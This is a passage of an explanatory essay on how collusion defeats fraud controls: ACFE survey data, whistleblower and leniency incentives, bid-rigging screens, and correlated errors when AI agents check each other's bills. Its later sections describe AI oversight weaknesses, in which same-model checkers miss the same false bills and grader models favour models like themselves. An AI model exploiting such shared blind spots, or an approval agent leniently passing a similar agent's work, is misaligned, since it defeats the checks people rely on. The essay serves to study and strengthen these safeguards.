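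Case selection matters even more, because each examiner reported only their largest case. About 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years. An examiner who had investigated a dozen small solo thefts and one large conspiracy would report the conspiracy. Collusive frauds tend to be larger, so they probably make up less than 49% of all the frauds these examiners investigated.

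The data can also be wrong in the other direction. If an investigator identifies the clerk but never discovers that the supplier was paying the clerk, the case is recorded with one perpetrator. Examiners must be reasonably sure who committed the fraud, which excludes the most doubtful cases but not those with a partner nobody suspected.

The 2026 study includes a chart meant to show how often fraud involved collusion in each type of organisation. It is best ignored, because its figures (44% for private companies, 25% for public companies and so on) are identical to those types' shares of all cases.

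### The frauds that nobody found

The survey covers only frauds that came to light, which affects its finding about duration as much as its counts. An undiscovered fraud has no detection date, so it cannot raise the median. If some conspiracies are never discovered, the 12-month median leaves out the cases in which collusion delayed detection the longest.

ACFE also asks examiners how much fraud costs in total, and they estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to it each year. Five percent of gross world product in 2024, which was $110.98 trillion, is more than $5.5 trillion. However, the 5% is a professional opinion rather than a measurement, and gross world product differs from the combined revenue of all organisations, which counts the same goods again each time one firm sells them to another. The estimate shows that examiners believe most fraud goes unseen, but it is little use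 for working out how much.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a way to measure the hidden part for one kind of fraud in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024). They studied securities fraud at large American public companies. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Let

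- *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, assumed to be the same for Andersen's former clients and for other companies
- *d* be the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal conditions
- *d\** be the higher chance under the added scrutiny, which cannot exceed 1.

The share of companies caught is then *F* × *d* among ordinary companies and *F* × *d\** among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown *F* and leaves *d* ÷ *d\**. Because *d\** is at most 1, this ratio is at least as large as *d*, so it is an upper limit on the normal chance of detection. The researchers put it at about one-third. They estimated that around 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

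The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were more fraudulent, the ratio would understate the normal detection rate. The cases also mostly involved companies misleading investors, not employees and suppliers cheating a company. The one-third figure therefore can't be used as a correction for billing fraud.

Undetected cases could greatly change the estimated share of workplace frauds that involve collusion. Suppose that organisations detect a third of these frauds. For every 100 known cases, 49 of them collusive, there would be 200 unknown ones. The true share would be 16% (49 out of 300) if none of the unknown cases involved collusion, and 83% (249 out of 300) if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share can't be determined from the survey alone.

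### Why the figures give no failure rate for agents

It would be convenient to take a number from this record, such as the 19% for override or the sixfold loss, and use it to estimate how often a chain of AI agents will pay a false bill. The data cannot support that, even for people. A failure rate requires two counts:

failure rate = false bills paid ÷ false bills submitted

The survey counts only frauds, not the false bills that controls stopped or the organisations that had the same weaknesses and suffered no fraud. The 33% for missing controls is therefore a share of frauds, not the chance of fraud where controls are missing. The survey doesn't report what share of all organisations lack controls. If it were a third, their absence would seem to make no difference, while if it were only 5%, their absence would seem very dangerous.

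The cases are also a poor match for agent failures, because ACFE's definition of fraud excludes honest mistakes, which are the closest human equivalent of an agent copying a figure.

The number of perpetrators in a fraud case also doesn't correspond to the number of agents in a chain. Three conspirators have each decided to take part, and each may want a share, whereas only one agent in the seven-agent purchasing chain enters a false figure. Nothing in the survey suggests that adding an eighth agent would increase the loss the way adding another thief might.

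To find its own chain's failure rate, a company would have to submit false bills and count how many the chain pays.

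## What has caught colluding people?

ACFE's cases show how known frauds were discovered, but they cannot show how often controls fail. For its 2026 study, ACFE asked examiners what first alerted the victim. Tips did so in 43% of cases, nearly three times the share for internal audit, the next most common method.

| What first exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
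| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| Police or other law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
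| Other | 5% | not given |

Employees gave 55% of the tips. About a third came from outsiders, mainly customers (21%) and vendors (11%). Outsiders are well placed to notice collusive billing. A supplier that refuses to pay a kickback, or keeps losing contracts to a more expensive rival, knows something that the buyer's records don't show. Colleagues can notice when someone is unusually close to a vendor or customer, which a clerk wouldn't find by comparing an order, a receiving record and an invoice. The fraudster had such a relationship in 29% of corruption cases, against 17% of all cases.

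The typical fraud exposed by a tip had run for a year, compared with six to eight months for frauds exposed by reconciliation, automated monitoring or surveillance. Those methods may seem faster only because they suit frauds that leave early traces in the accounts.

ACFE's figures for losses by detection method are less dependable, because its chart and its statistical table disagree. The table gives the same median loss, $138,000, for tips, internal audit and automated monitoring, but no method in the chart has that figure. The highest median is $890,000 in the chart and $500,000 in the table. The table covers only 1,044 cases, and tips exposed a third of them rather than 43%, so it evidently describes a different mix of frauds.

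ACFE also overstates the effect of training on tips. It reports that employees with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained employees would have supplied about two-thirds of the tips even if training made no difference. After adjusting for this, employee tips were about 1.2 times as common in cases where the organisation provided training.

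### Whether tips matter more in collusive cases

No published study appears to break down detection methods by number of perpetrators. ACFE's 2026 study reports detection and collusion separately, so its finding that tips exposed 43% of cases applies to frauds in general. Collusion occurred in 49% of cases, so tips could have exposed anywhere from none to 88% of the collusive ones.

Collusion could raise or lower the share, because each partner might talk but also leaves one fewer honest colleague who might notice the fraud.

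In an older survey summarised by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, tips exposed 50% of corruption cases but only 38% of both asset misappropriation and financial statement fraud. This is only indirect evidence on whether tips are more likely to expose groups. Corruption usually involves several people, but the difference may be better explained by the harm it often does to outsiders, such as a losing bidder, who then have a reason to complain. Most financial statement frauds in ACFE's 2026 study also involved several people, yet in the older survey tips exposed no higher share of these frauds than of asset misappropriation.

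### Controls that go with smaller losses

ACFE also compared frauds at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. The table shows the five most relevant to billing and, below them, three that help interpret the rest.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with / without | Difference | Median duration with / without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 55% lower | 10 / 18 months | 44% shorter |
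| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 53% lower | 9 / 16 months | 44% shorter |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 50% lower | 8 / 16 months | 50% shorter |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 49% lower | 8 / 12 months | 33% shorter |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 33% lower | 12 / 17 months | 29% shorter |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 50% lower | 12 / 18 months | 33% shorter |
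| Employee support programme | 63% | $80,000 / $125,000 | 36% lower | 12 / 12 months | none |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 7% lower | 8 / 12 months | 33% shorter |

These are associations, and they don't show that adding a control would cut losses by the same amount. A code of conduct doesn't involve checking stock or invoices, yet it is associated with the same difference in losses as surprise audits. Support programmes, which help employees with personal difficulties, are associated with a larger difference than hotlines. The most likely reason is that well-run organisations have many controls at once, so each control's figure partly reflects the others.

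Organisation size partly explains this. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline and 58% had data monitoring, compared with 24% and 17% of smaller ones. ACFE did ask which controls were in place when the fraud occurred, so the comparison excludes any that victims added afterwards.

A control can also lower the median loss without saving any money. Suppose three companies discover frauds of $50,000, $150,000 and $400,000, so the median is $150,000. If better monitoring at other companies then uncovers two $20,000 frauds that nobody would otherwise have noticed, the median drops to $50,000, even though the first three companies have lost as much as before.

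Some of the controls probably do work against collusion, because there is a plausible mechanism. A bribed receiving clerk can prepare for a scheduled stock count but not for a surprise one. Job rotation puts someone else on the loading dock, and the supplier then has to bribe the replacement or deliver all 100 units. Mandatory vacation has the same effect for a week or two. ACFE found that schemes by fraudsters who refused to take vacations were among the longest-lasting, with a median duration of at least 18 months.

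### Why automated monitoring rarely finds a fraud first

Data monitoring is associated with a 53% lower median loss, but only 3% of frauds first came to light through automated monitoring.

Those detections are too rare to explain the difference. About half of the victims (49%) had data monitoring. Even if all the automated detections happened there, they accounted for only about 6% of those organisations' frauds (3 ÷ 49). Suppose, generously, that these were the smallest frauds and would have become the largest without monitoring. The new median would then be the loss now at the 56th percentile. Judging by the spread of losses across the whole study, the median would rise from $70,000 to a little over $100,000, still well below the $150,000 at organisations without monitoring.

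How examiners classify cases may explain part of this. The control includes analysis by staff, but the detection method covers only automated monitoring. If software lists unusual payments and an auditor reading the list discovers a fake supplier, the examiner may well record the case as detected by internal audit.

Monitoring may also block a false invoice before it is paid, leaving no loss and no case to report. Employees who know about it may steal less, or keep each theft below the amount that attracts attention, as the couple at the advertising agency did with their $4,900 invoices. Organisations that can afford monitoring also tend to have the other controls. ACFE's data cannot separate these explanations.

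If the clerk and the supplier collude on a false count, every record matches and monitoring software may find nothing unusual. An earlier edition, ACFE (2004), found that internal controls exposed fewer frauds than accidents did, and that the frauds they exposed had the lowest median loss of any detection method, at $40,000. This fits the idea that controls catch simple thefts more easily than well-organised ones, but it could also mean that they catch frauds early.

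### Paying insiders to report

The US government rewards whistleblowers on a large scale, which few employers do. The False Claims Act imposes triple damages plus penalties on anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. It also lets a private person, often an insider, sue on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

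According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed 1,297 False Claims Act suits in the year to September 2025, the most in any year. The government opened 401 investigations of its own. Whistleblower suits, including ones from earlier years, accounted for $5.3 billion of the $6.9 billion in settlements and judgments. Over $5.7 billion of the total involved health care, where false claims include upcoding and bills for care that nobody provided.

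The long-run pattern is similar. In the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, which go back to October 1986, whistleblower suits make up 71% of both the new matters and the money. Whistleblowers have received almost $10 billion.

The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the 2025 total includes large judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, none of which the government has collected yet. Without that judgment, the total would be about $5.3 billion, below the $6.2 billion of 2014. The payments to whistleblowers also suggest that much of the money has not been collected, because the government bases them on what it collects. In cases that whistleblowers pursued without the government, they received 28% of the settlements and judgments in 2024 but only 2% in 2025.

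The statistics don't record how many people knew about each fraud or whether the whistleblower was an insider, so we don't know how many of these frauds involved collusion. Where insiders know of a fraud, Tirole's model helps explain why a reward of this size can break up a group. In the 80-unit delivery, the reward had to reach $1,600. That is the $2,000 overcharge (*R*) times 0.8 (*k*), the fraction of a bribe's value left after the risk of taking it. If federal money had paid for the parts, triple damages would be $6,000, and a whistleblower's share of 15% to 30% would be $900 to $1,800. Only a reward near the top of that range would outbid the supplier.

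The calculation changes if more people know. Each of them could claim the reward, *w*, so the supplier has to pay each one at least *w* ÷ *k*. For *n* people, silence is affordable only if

*n* × *w* ÷ *k* < *R*

At the lowest reward, $900, buying one person's silence costs the supplier at least $1,125, which still leaves a profit. Buying two people's silence costs at least $2,250, more than the whole overcharge. A reward too small to expose a supplier and one clerk can therefore expose a larger group. Nobody would bring a federal suit over $2,000, but the proportions are the same for larger sums. The example leaves out the per-claim penalties, which would raise the reward, and the long lawsuit and damaged career, which would reduce its value.

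The qui tam provisions face constitutional challenges. On September 1, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit overturned a 2024 ruling that the provisions violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officers. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that the lower court must still consider two other constitutional objections. Challenges are also pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

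### Immunity for the first to confess

Confession exposed only 1% of the frauds in ACFE's study. It is far more common among cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly fix prices or rig bids, because competition authorities reward it. Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel can escape punishment entirely, while later ones get smaller reductions or none.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of European truck makers that coordinated their prices for years. One of them, MAN, revealed the cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. The Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

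A simple example shows how this creates a race. Suppose two firms run a cartel that will bring each another $10 million. The fine is $40 million each, and there is a 10% chance that the authority will discover the cartel without help. If both firms confess, each has an even chance of being first. The expected result for one firm is:

| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
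| **Stay silent** | +$6 million | −$40 million |
| **Confess** | $0 | −$20 million |

A firm that fully trusts its partner does better by staying silent, while a firm that expects a confession should confess too. If *q* is the chance that the partner confesses, silence pays only when

6 × (1 − *q*) > 20 × *q*

which means *q* must be below about 23%. If the authority's own chance of discovering the cartel doubles to 20%, the 6 falls to 2 and the limit drops to about 9%. Leniency therefore works best when firms also fear discovery by other means.

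This may help explain why leniency applications have fallen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 61 of the 66 jurisdictions it surveys now have a leniency programme. But *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023) found that applications in OECD member countries dropped by 58% between 2015 and 2021. According to OECD (2025), applications across the surveyed jurisdictions recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, then fell by 20% in 2024.

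The OECD lists overreliance on leniency as one possible cause of the fall in leniency applications. If authorities stop looking for cartels themselves, firms have less reason to confess. Victims' lawsuits may also discourage firms from coming forward. But applications could also have fallen because past cases deterred new cartels, so the number of applications alone doesn't show whether enforcement is succeeding or failing.

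Authorities still depend heavily on confessions. According to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, all three British cartel cases in 2025 began with a request for immunity or leniency, as did two of the European Commission's three. The sample is very small and leaves out cartels that nobody confessed to and authorities never found.

The United States has now added rewards for individuals. Its antitrust prosecutors and postal service paid their first award, $1 million, to a person whose tip helped secure a $3.28 million fine against EBLOCK for bid rigging and fake bidding. Awards range from 15% to 30% of a criminal fine above $1 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) expects the programme to intensify the race to confess,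 since a firm must now worry that its own employees, as well as its partners, will report first.

### How a screen finds rigged bids

Competition authorities can also look for cartels without an informant by using screens, statistics that reveal suspicious patterns in bids. One of the simplest is the coefficient of variation, which measures how widely bids are spread relative to their size:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids ÷ average bid

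For example, four honest bidders for a road repair contract might each set a price based on their own costs and bid $100,000, $104,000, $113,000 and $123,000. The average is $110,000, the standard deviation is about $10,200, and the coefficient of variation is 9.3%.

Now suppose the same four firms form a cartel. They choose a winner, which bids 130, and the others submit cover bids of 133, 134 and 136, just high enough to lose. The average is 133.25, the standard deviation is 2.5, and the coefficient of variation falls to 1.9%. The losing bids no longer reflect each firm's costs, because the firms based them on the winner's bid.

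Real cartels have behaved in much this way. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes Swiss road builders who kept their cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the chosen winner's. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a review of the research, notes that several other studies found that the coefficient of variation falls while a cartel is active. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) suggests treating a halving of the typical value as a possible sign of collusion. The normal level differs between countries, so a fixed threshold from one market may mislead in another.

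In a three-way match, agreement between documents is a reason to pay, but in a screen, too much agreement between bids that should be independent is a reason to investigate.

An honest outsider can easily hide the pattern. If a fifth firm bids 108 against the cartel's four, the coefficient of variation rises to 9.0%, almost the same as in the honest tender. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculated screens for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender. Of the five possible groups of four in this example, four include the outsider and look normal, but the fifth contains only the cartel and still has a coefficient of 1.9%. They gave the lowest, highest and average values to a machine-learning program, which learned from past cases to tell rigged tenders from honest ones.

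### How often the screens are wrong

Wallimann and colleagues tested their method on records from two Swiss cartel investigations. When every bidder belonged to the cartel, machine-learning methods classified 81% to 83% of tenders correctly. When outsiders also bid, their method classified 67% to 84% correctly, depending on the sample, compared with 61% to 77% for an earlier machine-learning method that treated each tender as a whole. A simpler approach with fixed thresholds detected only 8% to 14% of the rigged tenders that included outsiders.

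Later methods did better by looking beyond single tenders. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions* examined groups of firms and classified about nine in ten correctly in Italy, Japan and Switzerland. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) linked tenders that shared many bidders and took place close together in time, so that evidence from one tender could help classify another. When tested on markets it had not learned from, their program was right on average 91% of the time across eight Swiss and Japanese markets, and 84% across twelve markets in five countries.

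Even a screen with 90% accuracy produces many false alarms if most tenders are competitive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen correctly classifies 90% of the rigged tenders and 90% of the competitive ones. It will flag 45 rigged tenders and 95 competitive ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice. In California, where there was no proven cartel, the program from Imhof and colleagues classified 94% to 99% of tenders as competitive. If all the tenders were competitive, its false-alarm rate was 1% to 6%.

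The same program performed poorly on a US milk market with a known cartel, because rigging had not noticeably changed the spread of bids there. Any such screen depends on collusion leaving a statistical trace. A cartel that knew about the screen could try to avoid leaving one by spreading its cover bids more widely.

The best-known success is also Swiss. Road builders in the See-Gaster region met once or twice a month to divide up contracts, using a shared table in which each firm put one star beside a job it wanted and two beside a job it wanted badly. The competition commission opened an investigation in 2013, mainly because of a statistical analysis of bids from 2004 to 2010. It found that the firms had discussed more than 400 contracts and tried to rig at least 200, and in 2016 it imposed fines of more than 5 million Swiss francs.

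The analysis had missed two of the eight firms, one because it had not bid in the tenders under study and the other because it was too small to stand out. It also came too late to stop the cartel, which had broken up in June 2009 after the commission searched firms in another region. But the investigation gave members a reason to talk, and two applied for leniency.

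## Why can two checks fail together?

A bid-rigging screen tests whether bids are more alike than they would be if the bidders acted independently. A company that checks each bill twice can similarly ask whether the two checks make the same mistakes more often than independent checks would.

Suppose two agents check every bill, and each misses 5% of the false ones. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both would miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of false bills, or 25 in 10,000. This is the usual argument for a second check, but it works only if every false bill is equally hard to spot.

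### Some bills are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the same problem in computer programs. For critical uses such as flight control, engineers can have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. The engineers hope the versions will not fail on the same inputs.

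The same reasoning applies to checks on bills. Let *m* be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular false bill. *m* is low for an obvious fake and higher for a subtle one. Let *p* be the average of *m* over all false bills, which is 5% in this example.

1. For any one bill, two checkers picked separately both miss it with probability *m* × *m*, or *m*².
2. Over all false bills, the chance that both miss is therefore the average of *m*².
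3. The variance of *m*, which measures how much it differs between bills, equals the average of *m*² minus *p*².

Rearranging the last step gives the joint-miss formula:

chance that both miss = *p*² + variance of *m*

A variance is never negative, so checkers picked this way miss the same bills at least as often as they would if they failed independently. The two rates are equal only if *m* is the same for every bill. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate does not make failures independent, because independence depends on how much the rate varies between bills.

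Their example uses two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap can be much larger with false bills. Suppose that for 90% of false bills, each checker has a 1% chance of missing the bill, and for the other 10%, a 41% chance.

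| False bills | Number | Chance of a miss | Missed by one check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 41% | 410 | 168.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% on average | 500 | 169 |

Each check still misses 5% of false bills overall, but 169 pass both, nearly seven times the 25 expected if the checks failed independently. The variance in the miss rate across bills is 0.0144, which accounts for the other 144. The second check catches 95% of all false bills but only 66% of those the first missed, because most of those are hard. A third check of the same kind would still leave about 69 undetected, compared with about one if the checks failed independently.

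In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it takes 17 versions of a program to get the failure rate below one in a billion, but five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

The 80-unit delivery is an extreme case. Once the receiving record shows 100, *m* is close to 100% for any checker that sees only the documents, so adding more of them would barely help.

A second check helps more if it tends to miss different bills from the first. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of joint failure. Suppose in the example that the second check also misses 5% overall, but the 1,000 bills that are hard for it are all easy for the first. Then only 9 false bills in 10,000 would pass both, even fewer than if the checks failed independently.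 A stockroom count might complement a document check in this way, since it doesn't depend on whether the paperwork looks right.

### From 25 to 500

If the second check simply repeats the first, it catches nothing new and all 500 bills get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers every case in between. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

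chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checks each miss 5% of 10,000 false bills, the expected number that both miss is 25 + 475*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The 169 bills in the example correspond to a correlation of about 0.30.

People who collude move the result toward 500 by agreement. If an accounts payable clerk has promised to pass whatever the receiving clerk passes, the second check adds nothing. Collusion can also raise the 5%, because a bribed clerk passes bills that an honest one would stop.

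Two agents that run on the same model can approach 500 without colluding. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the two checkers are picked separately, but a company that uses one model for both has made only one choice. If both agents also receive the same instructions and documents, the second will largely repeat the first's output, apart from random variation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a small example of how alike agents on the same model can be. The company started 30 of them at the same time and asked them to build a game, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models. But it warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make the same one.

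### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of whether people working separately make independent errors. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

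The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The researchers' statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students had often made the same mistakes. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults that the researchers examined first each appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers can't fully explain them.

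This experiment weakens the contrast between human clerks and agents. Clerks have different habits, but even people who never speak to each other may get the same hard cases wrong.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

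Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986, but this smaller excess doesn't show that agents are more independent than students. One very poor program failed 10,469 tests, and chance overlaps with it account for most of the 115. Among programs in a single language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times the expected number.

Using different agent products made identical failures only modestly less common. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products.

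Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected under independence.

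A majority vote differs from a payment chain, where any one check may be able to stop a bill. But in both cases, the benefit of having several voters or checks depends on how often they fail together.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

Checking a bill is closer to answering a question than to writing a program. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. In the set with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the set with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

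These percentages can't be used directly in the joint-miss formula because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. When the only question is whether to pay a bill, two wrong answers always match. The study is more useful for showing which models resemble each other. In the smaller collection, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

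Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They had to separate this from the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. In its simplest form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

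If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

The researchers then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An approval agent might likewise be too lenient with entries from an agent that resembles it.

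More capable models can make a pair of checks safer even if their errors become more correlated. If each check misses 2% of false bills instead of 5%, and the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the number that pass both falls from 169 to 102 in 10,000. If the errors were independent, only four would pass both at the 2% miss rate.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

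*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independence would have made this about 0.02%.

Kohli also tested whether the models were failing because the questions were hard for people too. On this dataset, human disagreement about the answers explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Models therefore seem to share difficulties that people don't have, so a bill that a clerk would easily recognize as false could be hard for every model in a chain to spot.

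Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. That estimate comes from drawing ten answers at random from the pool for each question, so it describes people who never confer, and a group of colluding clerks would do much worse.

Measuring models two at a time can also understate the risk in a longer chain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. On 17 of the problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that this would happen on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be as low as 3%, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

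### Do different model families help?

A company might buy its two checks from different developers to try to avoid shared errors. In the most direct test of this approach, Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 models from five families the same true and false claims and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one. Each verdict came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The table shows the results for one type of probe and figures from Chen and Kohli.

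| Source and measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues: correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims that both models accepted | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Chen: correlation of errors, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: correlation of errors, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli: correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Models from different families had less correlated errors in every row, but the difference was usually small. With a second type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues again found a lower correlation between families (0.35 against 0.42), but pairs from different families accepted slightly more false claims together (8.9% against 8.4%). Models with no relative in the study were less accurate than average, which raised the figure for different families. Without those models, both figures were 8.4%.

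The researchers conclude that choosing a checker by its family does little to reduce shared errors, but that may be too pessimistic for accurate checks. The models they tested wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false claims, and at that rate about half of the joint errors would happen even if the models were independent. Correlation matters more when two checks each miss only 5% of false bills. Reducing it from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut the false bills that pass both checks from 196 to about 149 in 10,000, if the new checker is as accurate as the old one.

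Model family also doesn't reliably predict how correlated two particular models' errors will be. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between a Claude and a Gemini model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities and found that their errors on each question were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme values. Errors from models in the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those from other models.

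In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The paper also tested replacing a single judge with two-stage arrangements. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the arrangement whose errors were least similar to the single judge's, and by 3 points with the one whose errors were most similar. The paper compared only six arrangements, but the result suggests choosing a second check by measuring how similar its errors are to those of the first.

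None of these experiments used invoices, and the newest models now outperform many of those tested, so a company has to test its own two checks to know how they behave.

### Measuring the overlap with planted bills

The most direct test is to plant false bills, with safeguards so that nobody actually pays them. Because the company knows which bills are false, it can count the misses:

1. Prepare *T* false bills and give all of them to each check separately.
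2. Count the bills that the first check misses (*F*₁), that the second misses (*F*₂), and that both miss.
3. Compare the last count with *F*₁ × *F*₂ ÷ *T*, the number expected under independence.

Nogueira and colleagues used this comparison for programs that fail the same tests. With 1,000 planted bills like those in the earlier example, each check would miss about 50. If the checks failed independently, both would miss the same bill in 2.5 cases on average, but the company would find about 17 such cases. With only 100 planted bills, it would find one or two, too few to show much about whether the checks fail independently.

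Each check has to be run separately on every planted bill to isolate the errors the checks would share without any contact. In a live chain, the second check might receive only the bills that the first had passed, and errors can also spread when one agent reads another's output.

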